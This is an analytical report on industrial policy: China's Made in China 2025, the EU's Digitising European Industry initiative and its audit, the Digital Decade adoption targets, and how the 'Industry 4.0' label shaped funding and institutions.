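No scorecard compares the plan's benefits with its full cost. The best cost figure for a single industry covers chips, where state-led investment since 2014 had passed $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the United States earmarked for chip production under its CHIPS and Science Act. Blaugher and colleagues expected that, after this spending, China would buy about 30 percent of its chips from local manufacturers by the end of 2025.

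According to Boullenois and colleagues, the waste arises because many local governments back their own companies in any industry Beijing names as a priority, and their projects duplicate one another. This creates more capacity than Chinese customers can use, particularly in cars, batteries and older types of chip, and leaves local governments with the bills. Companies sell the excess output abroad, which has enlarged China's trade surplus and brought conflict with its trading partners.

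Mischer reports that at least 20 percent of Chinese industrial companies were losing money, a share not seen since the early 2000s, and that electric vehicle makers were fighting a price war.

朱 and colleagues, writing in the Chinese academy's journal, acknowledge that some emerging industries have overcapacity and that some companies' revenue is growing while their profits are not. The 59 Chinese manufacturers among the world's 500 largest earned an average of $1.8 billion in 2024, compared with $5.1 billion for German manufacturers and $9.2 billion for American manufacturers on the list.

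A company can win market share by selling below cost, so China can meet a market-share target while its companies lose money. Chinese companies have more than 99 percent of the domestic market for simple numerically controlled machines, but their profits fell by 77 percent in 2024. Mischer thinks that Beijing accepts such losses in the hope that some of the many competitors will eventually achieve a technological breakthrough. If so, the losses are part of the strategy, and it is too early to say what they will achieve.

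### How much was due to the plan

Some of the progress would have come without Made in China 2025. Blaugher and colleagues judged that earlier state support had already put China on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015, and that the roadmap's targets for ships and high-speed rail largely followed the existing trend. China's share of new ship orders rose from 30 percent in 2015 to 74 percent in 2024, but nobody has estimated how much of that rise the earlier policies would have produced on their own. New Zealand's foreign ministry also dates the start of China's industrial transformation to before 2015, but says it accelerated notably after the plan's launch.

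Differences between the sectors are more informative, since all ten had the plan's backing. Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese companies advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market, often with state support, or were too new to have an established world leader. Electric cars met all three conditions. Airliners need even more capital, but Boeing and Airbus had decades of experience and guarded their know-how. The plan may have sped up progress in industries where China had a good chance of success, but it did not create that chance everywhere. This fits Branstetter and Li's finding that the listed companies the plan targeted gained little in productivity.

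The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to all of China from October 2022. Blaugher and colleagues think this probably delayed China's advanced chip industry, but it came too late to explain why China missed the 50 percent mark in 2020. The South China Morning Post argues that restrictions made China more self-reliant, and cites the space programme, which had to manage without American parts.

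Chinese-made cotton-picking machines took over the domestic market after the United States restricted dealings with companies that use Uyghur forced labour in Xinjiang, where most Chinese cotton grows. The domestic share rose, which was the roadmap's goal, but farmers had switched because they could no longer easily buy foreign machines.

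## EU targets, audits and official monitoring

Chinese planners set more than 250 targets for individual industries. The European Commission set one for manufacturing as a whole, which was to make up a fifth of the EU's economy by 2020, and later set another for the investment that Digitising European Industry would bring about. The EU clearly missed the first target. Nobody can say for certain whether it met the second, because most of the national authorities involved did not record the spending in a form that could be added up. Since 2022 the EU has also had targets for the share of companies using particular technologies, and progress towards these is much easier to measure.

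### Manufacturing at 20 percent of GDP

The European Commission set the first target in *A Stronger European Industry for Growth and Economic Recovery* (2012), which aimed to raise industry from around 16 percent of GDP to "as much as 20%" by 2020. The Commission counted only manufacturing as industry and measured GDP at factor cost, which leaves out VAT and other taxes on products and so makes manufacturing's share larger. For example, if manufacturers produce €16 of every €100 of value added and product taxes add another €11, manufacturing makes up 16 percent of GDP at factor cost but 14.4 percent at market prices, the more usual measure.

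Press reports of the launch differed on the starting point. IndustryWeek's *EU Executive Outlines Bid for New Industrial 'Revolution'* (2012) reported that the industry commissioner, Antonio Tajani, put it at 16.6 percent, while REB News' *European recycling standards proposed as part of resource market shake-up* gave 15.6 percent. The one-point difference is about a quarter of the intended rise. Tajani also called 20 percent the goal, although the phrase "as much as" makes it an upper limit.

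The target was ambitious. To go from 16 to 20 percent of the economy between 2011 and 2020, manufacturing had to grow 31 percent more than everything else, or about 3 percent a year faster. Instead, its share fell from 15.4 percent in 2008 to 15.1 percent about five years later, according to Drives & Controls. To reach the target by 2020 from there, manufacturing would have had to outgrow the rest of the economy by about 5 percent a year.

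The EU missed its 20 percent target. On the usual measures, manufacturing's share of the economy was still around 15 or 16 percent in 2020, and it has stayed near that level since. Britain's departure from the EU in early 2020 raised the share slightly, because manufacturing is a smaller part of the British economy than of most others in the EU. Statisticians also use "industry" for a broader group that includes mining, energy and water supply. On that definition the EU was already much closer to 20 percent in 2012, so a figure near 20 percent for a recent year does not show that the EU met the target.

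The missed target is weak evidence about Industry 4.0. Advanced manufacturing was only one of six priorities in the 2012 plan, alongside others such as smart grids and bio-based products, and the Commission was still writing about a "Third Industrial Revolution". Manufacturing's share of GDP at current prices can also fall when the technology works, if networked factories make the same goods more cheaply and competition forces them to cut their prices.

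### Adding up the €50 billion

The European Commission's April 2016 communication announcing Digitising European Industry put the initiative's investment target at close to €50 billion over five years. *Digital Single Market* (2016), a set of questions and answers the Commission issued the same day, put it at over €50 billion and broke it down. The table gives the amounts in billions of euros.

| Purpose | EU | Member states and regions | Industry | Total |
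|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Innovation Hubs | 0.5 | 5 | – | 5.5 |
| Public-private research partnerships | 4 | 1 | 17 | 22 |
| National research programmes | – | 15 | – | 15 |
| First production lines for new electronic components | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 6.3 |
| **Subtotal** | **4.8** | **22** | **22** | **48.8** |
| European Cloud Initiative (research data and supercomputers) | 2 | 4.7, public and private | | 6.7 |
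| **Total** | | | | **55.5** |

Both totals can therefore be right, since "close to" describes the sum without the cloud initiative and "over" describes the sum with it. But the breakdown in the communication was different again, with about €35 billion for research and other national efforts, up to €5 billion for hubs and €10 billion for first production lines.

In 2016 the €50 billion investment figure included the EU's contribution. According to the European Commission's *The 'Digitising European Industry' Initiative* (2018), close to €5 billion of EU money would mobilise "at least €50 billion additional" investment, so the figure no longer included the EU's contribution.

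The Commission controlled only about a tenth of the money. The €15 billion from national research programmes depended on member states setting aside a combined €3 billion a year, which the Commission could not make them do.

According to the communication, more than €20 billion of the partnership money was already planned when the Commission launched the initiative. That is at least two fifths of the €50 billion that the initiative was going to "mobilise", so reaching the full amount would not have shown that the initiative had brought in all of it.

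The Commission justified the effort with a consultancy forecast, later cited by the ECA, of more than €110 billion a year in extra revenue. The 2016 version specified a period, the next five years. Eighteen months later, a Commission progress brochure of November 2017 changed "will add" to "can add", which made the forecast an estimate of potential.

### A hub for every company

The hubs, usually based at a university department or research centre, were meant to be the part of the initiative most visible to companies. The Commission promised in 2016 that every industry, "large or small, high-tech or not", would have access to the hubs' knowledge and testing facilities.

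The EU met its commitments for its own spending. The ECA counted €502 million of research funding for hubs between 2016 and 2020, compared with the promised €500 million. The partnerships received €5.3 billion, compared with the promised €5 billion, but only if one includes €980 million from 2014 and 2015, before the initiative existed.

The number of hubs is much less certain. The Commission reported more than 450 existing hubs in an online catalogue in its November 2017 brochure, but more than 200 in operation in its factsheet four months later. By the end of 2019 the catalogue listed 498, of which 309 were operational and 189 in preparation. Organisations themselves declared that they met the criteria, and consultants checked the declarations through desk reviews. The national authorities that the ECA interviewed were not involved in these checks.

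The hubs were also unevenly spread. Spain had 51 in operation, Italy 38 and Germany 29, while Bulgaria, Malta and Slovakia had none. In 2018 the Commission judged that 13 countries, mainly in central and eastern Europe, had too few, and it wrote to their governments to suggest using EU regional funds. Of 28 hubs that gave the auditors information, 16 had received EU research money and only four money from the main regional fund.

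National governments were also building their own networks. Germany supported 26 competence centres and 12 digital hubs, but only 14 of these 38 appeared among the 55 German entries in the EU catalogue. In Poland's first national competition for hubs, in 2019, only two of the five winners were among the 13 Polish organisations in the catalogue. A small company looking for help could find two lists that only partly overlapped. It might also face several questionnaires for measuring how digital it was, as the auditors found four such methods in Poland alone.

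By the end of 2019, hubs had used the EU's research money to help about 2,000 SMEs test digital innovations. That is roughly one in 11,500 of the EU's approximately 23 million SMEs. The Commission objected that these companies were trailblazers whose experiments others could copy, and that the figure left out hubs with national or regional funding. Both points are fair, but even if a hundred companies had copied each of the 2,000, the total would still have been less than 1 percent of SMEs.

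### The auditors in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Portugal

For its July 2020 special report, the ECA visited four countries, chosen to differ in location and in their progress with digitalisation. It also examined eight regional and national spending programmes and nine projects. A sample of four countries out of 28 is too small to give a reliable EU average, but it can show whether the initiative worked as intended in very different places.

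The auditors thought the initiative was soundly based, and officials and companies liked the idea of hubs. The initiative was less successful at influencing national strategies. Germany hardly needed it, since the Commission had drawn on Industrie 4.0 when designing it. Hungary and Poland, which had more to gain, still had no comprehensive strategy for digitalising industry more than three years after the launch. Hungary had seven sector strategies, none with an action plan, and those it had adopted did not focus on the sectors that lagged furthest behind. Poland had planned to open a national platform for industry in October 2017 but did not open it until 2019.

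The Commission's tools were mostly meetings, reports and working groups. It also ran a service that gave governments tailored help with reforms, but by the end of 2019 only Lithuania had asked it for help with digitalising industry. The auditors found no clear evidence that any of the four countries had changed a strategy because of a good example presented at a Commission event. Governments did not share their failures either, though these might have been more useful. The Commission replied that it had never excluded bad experiences, but that no member state had offered one.

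The EU's structural and investment funds, which mainly support poorer regions, had more than €20 billion available for digital investment between 2014 and 2020, four times the research money that the Commission had promised. The auditors spoke to eight of the offices that manage these funds. None had received guidance from the Commission on using the funds for this purpose, and two first heard of the Digitising European Industry initiative from the auditors. The Commission replied that it dealt with national governments, which suggests that those governments did not pass the information on.

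### Spending without a label

Officials could not trace the regional money because Digitising European Industry began in the middle of the 2014–2020 funding period. The EU plans these funds in seven-year periods and fixes at the start which categories of spending the member states must report. The initiative therefore had no category of its own, and one programme might record a grant for networked machines as research while another recorded it as support for small companies.

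Portugal's authorities avoided this by counting the applications, grants and investment in every call for Industry 4.0 projects from 2017 onwards. Six of the other seven offices had nothing similar. Even Portugal's figures did not cover what the factories did with the money and projects.

The Commission nevertheless replied that there was evidence "that the €50 billion target is being met", citing a study that estimated national funding for digitising industry at about €3.26 billion in 2019. Over five years that comes to €16 billion, enough to cover the €15 billion expected from national research programmes. Public support was probably higher, because the study left out tax incentives and some smaller schemes. The funding figure does not show whether companies invested the €22 billion expected of them, which was the largest part of the plan outside government budgets. The target may well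 have been met, but the auditors objected that the Commission had no good way of knowing.

### Following a grant and measuring its effect

One of the nine projects was at a Hungarian company that wanted to connect its machines, collect their data and analyse them with AI. It applied for a grant in March 2018, signed the agreement a year later and received about €75,000 in advance. After two postponements, the project's deadline was February 2021. The auditors could establish all of this from documents. In a case like this, auditors can establish whether the money reached the right company, whether the company bought what it had promised, and whether anyone had written down what the project was supposed to achieve.

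An audit of this kind cannot establish whether the grant made the factory more productive. To find out, someone would have to compare the factory with similar companies that got no grant, as the Bank of Italy and the Italian finance ministry did for Italy's tax credit. The ECA did not attempt this. It cited a European Investment Bank study in which digital companies performed better, but those companies may have been better run to begin with.

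The lack of outcome indicators is therefore not evidence that the initiative failed, since hubs could have helped thousands of companies without anyone recording it. Indicators alone would not have shown that it succeeded either. At the time of the audit, 54 percent of large companies and 17 percent of SMEs counted as highly digitised. If the Commission had set a target of 25 percent for SMEs and they had reached it, they might have done so because software had become cheaper or because the pandemic had forced them to sell online. An indicator would still have been valuable, because the Commission could have seen early that something was wrong if the figure failed to rise.

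### After the audit

The Commission accepted all nine of the auditors' recommendations. The Council of the European Union (2020), where the member states' governments meet, asked the Commission to take them into account. Several later changes match what the auditors wanted, although most were part of new programmes rather than revisions to the old one.

The auditors recommended defining common indicators and target values by June 2021. The EU did this in December 2022, when it adopted the Digital Decade programme, with targets for 2030 and a progress report every year. For the hubs, the auditors wanted proper selection criteria, a minimum set of services and compulsory reporting of results. The Commission planned to include these in a new funding programme, Digital Europe, under which governments would nominate hubs and the Commission would choose among them. A March 2020 draft provided for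 between 128 and 260 hubs. Even 260 would mean one hub for about 88,000 SMEs, so most companies could expect little more than advice.

Governments now also publish what they intend to spend. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) lists €48.4 billion for the digitalisation of SMEs in national plans. This figure is for planned spending, not payments. Money for AI is still often difficult to identify because governments bundle it with wider digital programmes.

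The EU's next large funding programme, the Recovery and Resilience Facility, drew similar criticism. It paid for digital projects across the EU after the pandemic. Table.Media's *EU Court of Auditors* (2025) reported that the EU's auditors had concluded that member states did not direct the money at their most urgent digital needs. The headline of heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* described the effect on digitalisation as "hardly measurably" visible. The facility is a separate programme, so this criticism does not prove that the Commission ignored the 2020 recommendations, but it suggests that the weakness went beyond one badly timed initiative.

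The European Commission seems to have gained some influence over national policy. By its own count, member states acted on 64 percent of the 186 recommendations it had made to individual countries. Only 11 percent of the recommendations led to significant changes, while 53 percent led to "some".

### Digital Decade targets for 2030

The Digital Decade programme continues the aims of Digitising European Industry with two targets for companies. By 2030, 75 percent of companies should use cloud computing, data analytics or AI, and more than 90 percent of SMEs should have at least a basic level of digital intensity. The latest values are for 2025. The last two columns give the Commission's projections if governments take no further action.

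| Share of companies | 2023 | 2025 | Projected for 2030 | Projected year of reaching 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three technologies | 54.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% | 2033 |
| AI | 8.1% | 20.0% | 54.3% | 2035 at the earliest |
| Cloud (intermediate or advanced services) | 39.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 2040 at the earliest |
| Data analytics | 33.3% | 39.9% | 51.9% | 2047 |

How far the EU is from the target depends heavily on the word "or". If one technology is enough, the EU is 11.8 percentage points short with five years to go, so the share has to rise by about 2.4 points a year. It rose by more than 4 points a year between 2023 and 2025, and at that pace it would pass 75 percent in 2028, two years early.

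The Commission nevertheless expects a near miss, because it assumes that adoption will slow down. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as the remaining companies have less money, skill or use for them. The assumption is reasonable, but the projected slowdown is sharp, to about 1.7 points a year. The Commission therefore projects that the EU will miss the target, even though it describes the 2025 figure as exactly on the ideal path to it.

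The Commission also measures each technology separately against 75 percent, and there the gap is much wider. Company use of AI would have to rise by 11 points a year. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports that use among companies with at least ten employees rose by 6.5 points in 2025, from 13.5 to 20 percent. In Denmark it rose by 14.5 points that year, the largest increase in the EU, to 42 percent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). At the low end, Romania was at 5.2 percent and Poland at 8.4 percent. For the EU average to reach 75 percent, the typical country would have to go far beyond Denmark's current level.

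AI use is growing so fast that any projection to 2030 is unreliable. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of companies using AI rose by almost 12 percentage points, but the share using at least one of the three technologies rose by only 8.5, probably because many companies that start using AI already use the cloud.

These figures are also weak evidence about factories. Eurostat counts a company as an AI user if it uses AI for anything, and the most common use in 2025 was analysing written text. An OECD study that the Commission cites found that AI use among EU manufacturers rose from 7 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2024, mostly for language and office tasks. Uses closer to production, such as detecting faults in images, were rarer. Bitkom's figure for AI use in German industry, 40 percent, is probably higher because Bitkom surveyed only companies with at least 100 employees, two years later,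 and in a country with more industry than most.

Among companies that had considered AI and decided against it, the most common reasons were a lack of expertise, cited by 71 percent, and unclear legal consequences, cited by 53 percent. Advice and testing facilities could help with the lack of expertise, so the original reason for the hubs still applies.

The EU is on course to meet its target for SMEs. The share of SMEs with basic digital intensity rose from 57.9 percent in 2023 to 71.4 percent in 2025, and the Commission projects 92 percent for 2030. But the standard is low, because a company needs to use only four of the twelve technologies Eurostat checks for. A fast internet connection and social media both count, so a metalworking shop can qualify without connecting any of its machines.

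Adoption targets are an improvement on the €50 billion because they measure what companies do rather than what governments and investors spend. But none of them measures productivity, which they are meant to raise. The Commission puts the EU's labour productivity almost 20 percent below that of the United States and attributes the gap mainly to differences in the production and use of digital technology. The EU could meet all the company targets in 2030 without closing that gap. The Commission planned to review the programme later in 2026 and left open whether it would propose different targets.

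## Research on what the name Industry 4.0 did for funding and institutions

Historians and economists mostly named the earlier industrial revolutions in retrospect. French writers were using the phrase "industrial revolution" by the 1830s, and the historian Arnold Toynbee made it popular in English in the 1880s, about a century after the first cotton mills. The founders of Industry 4.0 named their revolution in 2011 and then asked ministries and companies to carry it out.

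Habraken and Bondarouk (2018), in *Smart industry or smart bubbles*, cite the engineers Rainer Drath and Alexander Horch and call the 2011 announcement of a fourth industrial revolution unique. That is slightly too strong, because according to Slate's *The World Economic Forum Is Wrong* (2016), Albert Carr announced a "fourth industrial revolution" in 1940, when the new technology was modern communications. Others announced fourth revolutions in the decades that followed. The 2011 announcement was new in that a government built research budgets and committees around it.

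### Forecasting a revolution that has only a name

Fjodorovs and Dieterle point out that single key technologies largely shaped the earlier industrial revolutions, whereas the founders of Industry 4.0 used the name for a combination of existing and future technologies. They think this also slowed adoption, because no single invention put companies under immediate pressure to act. The spread of steam power can be measured by counting engines and horsepower, but forecasters had no agreed unit to count for Industry 4.0. *The Emergence and Rise of Industry 4.0* (Madsen, 2019) cites a finding of more than 100 definitions of the term, which helps explain how surveys could report adoption rates from 4 to 97 percent.

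The baseline was just as unclear. Large carmakers had long put a barcode on each car body at the start of the line and used it to fit the options the customer had ordered. Industry 4.0 promised workpieces that carry their own instructions, and the barcodes already did much of this. A forecaster who counts them as Industry 4.0 will find a larger effect than one who includes them in the baseline.

No one said what would count as completing Industrie 4.0, so the expected date could move without anyone having to admit that an earlier one had passed without a revolution. In 2011 the founders expected the change within the next decade. *Gesellschaftswissenschaftliche Perspektiven auf Industrie 4.0*, a German social science work on the subject, cites a 2016 forecast of 2025 at the earliest. In 2022 two of the founders, Henning Kagermann and Wolfgang Wahlster, wrote that Industrie 4.0 still had a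 long way to go and set out an agenda for another ten years.

*The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* draws on the history of the first industrial revolution to propose five criteria for identifying later ones. The change must involve new technology, and it must alter how people work, how workers and employers deal with one another and how communities live. It must also reach societies and economies worldwide. By these criteria, the second and third revolutions qualify, but there has been no fourth. The criteria are demanding, and perhaps no technology could meet them in ten or fifteen years. But the founders of Industry 4.0 chose the word "revolution", and forecasts were for results within about that time.

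The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer raised the more basic objection that people predict the future from past experience, so they have no basis for predicting the effects of a technology that really breaks with the past. The growth studies extrapolated from the past by multiplying each sector's existing value added by an expected percentage. A defender could fairly reply that the forecasts are more believable because most of the underlying estimates concerned familiar things such as scrap, stocks and waiting times, but this also makes the change less revolutionary.

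### Who spread the name

For her main work on the name, a discourse analysis published in 2017, Pfeiffer read more than 220 publications from 2009 to 2015 for the opinions and economic interests expressed in them. In her account, the story began after the financial crisis, when consultancies published studies in 2009 and 2010 warning that the old industrial countries were losing ground to Asia. One competitiveness index ranked Germany eighth in manufacturing and marked it down for high labour costs.

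In January 2011 the World Economic Forum started three initiatives on the future of manufacturing. Volkswagen, Bosch and Daimler took part, as did Siegfried Russwurm of Siemens, who later became a spokesman for the Plattform Industrie 4.0. The name Industrie 4.0 appeared in Hannover three months later. Pfeiffer concluded that Industrie 4.0 came from professional agenda-setting by an international business elite, and that Germany was neither its inventor nor its leading actor.

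Pfeiffer's material is good evidence that the arguments were circulating before the name existed and that some of the same people were involved in both. It is weaker evidence that Davos set the German programme in motion, since the founders had settled on the name at the end of 2010, before the Forum started its three initiatives. The two accounts also have more in common than her conclusion suggests, because Kagermann and Wahlster themselves wrote that they had wanted to make the German economy more resilient in response to the financial crisis. The Forum's later influence is easier to see. In 2016 it made the fourth industrial revolution the theme of its Davos meeting, and its founder, Klaus Schwab, published a book of that name applying the idea far beyond factories.

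Reischauer (2018) argues in *Industry 4.0 as policy-driven discourse to institutionalize innovation systems in manufacturing* that Industry 4.0 is better understood as a policy-driven discourse than as a revolution. The purpose of the discourse, on this account, is to tie business, universities and politics together in lasting innovation systems. If so, its lasting results should be organisations and routines for cooperation, which can be checked. The argument itself only classifies Industry 4.0 and cannot establish how much the discourse achieved. Schroeder, in *Germany's Industrie 4.0 Strategy*, supports the claim that policy drove the discourse, writing that no other debate about growth in Germany in those years had such a strong push from state research policy or such close links to both employers and unions.

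Madsen treats Industry 4.0 as a management fashion, an idea whose popularity depends on the people who sell it as well as on the managers who want it. By this theory, an idea spreads best if it has a catchy label, is vague enough for people to interpret in their own way, promises better performance and seems to apply everywhere. Industry 4.0 fits all four criteria well. Its vagueness let other fields borrow the "4.0", and by 2019 authors had written about Work 4.0, Education 4.0, Care 4.0 and Neighbourhood 4.0. Consultancies and software companies such as SAP found a market for Industry 4.0 products and services.

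Industry 4.0 was an unusual management fashion because it came from Germany and governments paid for much of its spread. Most management fashions come from the United States or Japan, and consultants usually launch them. Madsen suggests that a consultancy might have avoided a version number, because "4.0" implies that a 5.0 will follow.

The study is based on desk research. Madsen searched for papers that raised the possibility of a fad or buzzword, then followed their references and the later papers that cited them. Pfeiffer's paper was one of the key starting points, so the two studies are not independent, and a search that starts from sceptical papers will tend to find more of them. This problem affects Madsen's own counts less. Google searches for "Industry 4.0" were rare until 2013 or 2014 and surged from 2015, and the number of academic publications grew exponentially between 2012 and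 2018. Both counts measure attention to the idea, and Madsen found little systematic research on its effects on companies.

Other critics ask whose interests the name served. Fuchs (2018), in *Industry 4.0*, calls it the new German ideology, after Marx and Engels. Moll, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, argues that Schwab's version furthers the interests of economic elites. Other groups also benefited. Equipment makers got publicity, researchers got grants, and unions got a say in the programme from early on, which may be why there was so little open opposition in Germany. These arguments don't show whether the forecasts were right, because a name can serve its sponsors and still describe a real change.

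### Forecasts that need believers

Sociologists have studied since at least the early 2000s how predictions affect events before anyone knows whether they are true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that ventures in science and technology depend on promises for their momentum, especially before a product reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody has demonstrated its value. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers formed in 2002, adds that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the results. Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016), in *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations*, a study of graphene, list market forecasts alongside visions and scenarios as a regular part of how new technologies are governed.

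In a hypothetical example, a machine builder could add a common data connection to every machine for €2,000, but customers will pay for it only if they have software that reads the data. A software company could write that software, but only if enough machines have the connection, so each company waits for the other. Then a respected institute forecasts that 80 percent of factories will be networked in five years. If both companies believe the forecast, both invest, and if enough others do the same, it comes true partly because it was published.

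An exaggerated forecast can start this process as well as a careful one. If the true figure turns out to be 40 percent, the forecast was wrong but useful, because the connection and the software still exist. If it is 5 percent, both companies have wasted their money. In either case, we don't know what they would have done with the money otherwise, which is the baseline problem again.

The German chronology only partly fits this theory. The government adopted Industrie 4.0 as a project in November 2011, and by 2014 the research and economics ministries were supporting it with €200 million. The growth forecasts from Bitkom, PwC, BCG and Roland Berger appeared in 2014 and 2015, so they cannot have attracted the first public money. The name and the vision must have attracted it, perhaps helped by the working group's early talk of gains of up to 30 percent.

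The forecasts may have done more to keep support going. In 2022 the acatech review *Towards the Next Decade of Industrie 4.0* still cited Roland Berger's estimate that German industry could create €425 billion in value by 2025. According to the review, the government wanted to exploit that potential by raising industry's share of German value added from about 20 percent in 2021 to 25 percent in 2030. The estimate had become an argument for a new target, although it was due in three years and there was little sign that it had come true.

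At an acatech event in November 2024, Björn Sautter of the automation company Festo, who sits on the Platform's steering committee, said that a shared vision was needed to pool effort and investment, and gave the moon landing as an example. The example is revealing because President Kennedy had set a date for the landing and everyone could see whether the astronauts had arrived.

High expectations can also make a company's activity hard to interpret. Pfeiffer (2018) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a company is pursuing an overall Industrie 4.0 strategy or a number of unconnected projects, and that automation experts are often not leading the work. Sociologists who did fieldwork at a medium-sized German company known as an Industrie 4.0 model concluded that it had met the demands on it by putting on a show of digitalisation, centred on a highly advanced smart factory. Surveys that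 ask managers whether they use Industry 4.0 would count such a company as an adopter.

### A platform, a research field and copies abroad

The Plattform Industrie 4.0 has outlasted the period that most of the forecasts covered. In 2015 the associations' platform became a larger body based at the research and economics ministries, and its research council was still active at the end of 2024. The Plattform's vision for 2030 has three aims, none of which is a growth figure: sovereignty (companies' control over their own data and choice of suppliers), interoperability and sustainability. Related projects such as Manufacturing-X, which is meant to let companies share production data along supply chains, continue the work under other names.

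A research field also developed. German research on Industrie 4.0 has four official themes: business models, technological trends, methods and tools, and work and society. Kagermann and Wahlster counted more than 1,000 project consortia, 10,000 conferences and 100,000 publications in the first ten years. Madsen suspects that German subsidies may explain part of the growth in publications, because researchers follow funding. If so, the figures are a better measure of the programme's spending than of its success.

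Other countries copied the idea, or at least the "4.0" label. Besides China and Italy, Madsen lists initiatives in Sweden, Belgium, Spain, Austria and Japan. Governments that used the name did not always adopt the German policy. Germany paid mainly for research and demonstration, whereas Italy cut taxes for companies that bought connected machines, so the results of the Italian scheme are weak evidence about the German one.

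### What the Asset Administration Shell does

The Platform's most concrete products are technical. The first was RAMI 4.0, a reference architecture presented in 2015. It is a three-dimensional chart for sorting standards. One axis runs from a single product up to the networked world outside the factory, another follows a machine from design to scrapping, and the third runs from the physical object through its data to the business that uses them. Engineers can place each existing standard in the chart to see where two overlap or none exists, but the chart does not connect anything by itself.

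The Asset Administration Shell is closer to a working tool. It is a standard digital description of a physical thing, such as a motor, that software from any supplier should be able to read. Suppose a factory replaces a broken motor with one from another maker. Without a common description, an engineer looks up the new motor's data sheet and types the values into several programs. One maker may write "rated speed" where another writes "nominal rpm", and a program cannot tell that they mean the same thing. With the shell, it works like this:

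1. The new motor has a unique identifier, for example in a code on its nameplate, which leads to its shell.
2. The shell contains separate modules, called submodels, for subjects such as technical data, maintenance documents or carbon footprint.
3. Every value in a submodel has a reference to a shared dictionary that defines it and its unit.
4. The factory's software looks for the dictionary entry for rated speed and finds 1,480 revolutions per minute, whatever the maker calls it.

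This would help with the problem that keeps many German factories at an early stage, which is that each program defines a part differently. It works only if the motor maker fills in the submodel correctly and the factory's software can read it. A common description also does not identify which of a company's old records are wrong.

### Testing the founders' claim of success

In their 2022 account, Kagermann and Wahlster argue that Industrie 4.0 has become an international brand, as German as "kindergarten" and "autobahn", and has made Europe the world's most innovative factory supplier. They make little use of growth figures. They also credit Industrie 4.0 with bringing industry, unions, politicians and researchers together on a common platform, and they regard shared standards as decisive for what comes next.

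The founders are right about the brand, since search figures, foreign programmes and the Davos agenda all show that the idea spread. It is less clear whether this helped Germany. The best-known foreign programme, Made in China 2025, aimed to replace the kind of machines that Germany exports, and in MHP's 2026 survey China scored far higher on Industry 4.0 than the German-speaking countries. On factory supply, the founders repeat Wahlster's argument about the components in every smart factory, but that argument doesn't measure market share.

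The claim about standards is better founded but more modest than it may sound, since Kagermann and Wahlster themselves call the shell only a promising attempt. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets worldwide standards for electrical equipment, published the first part of a standard for it at the end of 2023, more than twelve years after Hannover and about two years before the forecasts fell due. That is an achievement for a national programme, and such standards can be useful for decades. But the programme did not create every standard in use. OPC UA is older than the name Industrie 4.0, and an American industry consortium drew up its own reference architecture in 2015.

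The founders, Kagermann and Wahlster, overstate progress when they write that making all production and supply-chain data available digitally is "largely achieved". Two years earlier acatech, which Kagermann had led, reported that only 4 percent of surveyed companies could see from their data what was happening in production. The statement fits the newly built factories that the founders also describe, but hardly German industry as a whole.

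Reischauer's interpretation therefore fits what happened better than the growth forecasts do. The programme most clearly produced lasting cooperation between ministries, companies and universities. The value of that cooperation is harder to judge, because nobody has compared Germany's standards work with what the associations and standards bodies would have done without the idea of a fourth industrial revolution to organise it around.

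### Japan's fifth-generation computer

Japan had given a technology project a generation number thirty years earlier. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build the "fifth-generation computer". Engineers had numbered the first four generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips with very many circuits. The fifth was defined by what it was meant to do, which was to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once and programming based on formal logic. The name made it sound like the next step in the same series, although the planners had changed the basis for the numbering.

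The ministry spent roughly $400 million. The researchers built working parallel machines and the software to run them, but no commercial line of computers followed. Ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that there was little demand for specialised machines. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

People abroad who believed the forecast spent more than Japan did. American computer and chip companies set up a joint research company, MCC, and the US defence research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey Programme. The European Community's ESPRIT programme followed in 1984, though it also grew out of older worries about American and Japanese competition. That year the US Congress also passed a law that reduced the antitrust risks for competitors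 doing joint research in ventures like MCC. Some of this money would no doubt have gone into computing anyway, but fear that the forecast would come true helped to build research institutions abroad, even though it failed in Japan.

The Japanese project was easier to judge than Industry 4.0 because it had a fixed end date and its planners had promised a machine. After ten years, outsiders could examine the machine and its sales. Industry 4.0 describes a general condition of industry, so its supporters can always point to a better factory and find a reason to continue.

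### China drops the name and keeps the policy

The name Made in China 2025 attracted opponents because the plan and its roadmap showed foreign governments which industries China hoped to take over, and by when. In 2018 the Trump administration used the plan as a main piece of evidence in its case for tariffs on Chinese goods. Chinese officials and state media then used the name much less, and Premier Li Keqiang left it out of the government's annual work report in March 2019. The report promoted "Intelligent Plus", a new slogan for bringing digital technology into manufacturing.

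Boullenois and colleagues found that the policies continued under other names, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering was still evaluating the old roadmap in 2026. A government can evidently continue a programme like this without its label once ministries, funds and local officials have taken it up. It is less clear whether China could have started the programme without a label, because the government had used the name to build support at home for three years before it became a liability abroad.

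### Industry 5.0

Madsen had expected a successor to Industry 4.0, and researchers had already proposed an "Industry 5.0" by 2016. Japan's government had adopted "Society 5.0", which numbers the stages of society starting with hunting and gathering. In January 2021 the European Commission's research department took up Industry 5.0 as a policy idea. Fjodorovs and Dieterle summarise its aims as putting people at the centre, sustainability, and resilience to shocks such as broken supply chains. At that point most companies in acatech's survey had not reached the stage that acatech defines as the start of Industry 4.0.

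The first four industrial revolutions were defined by technology, while the fifth is defined by values. The numbering hides this change, as it did with the fifth-generation computer. *From „Industry 4.0“ to „Society 5.0“ and „Industry 5.0“* (Banholzer, 2022) discusses the new labels as value- and mission-oriented policies. The Commission presented Industry 5.0 as a complement to Industry 4.0, so a company does not have to finish one before starting the other.

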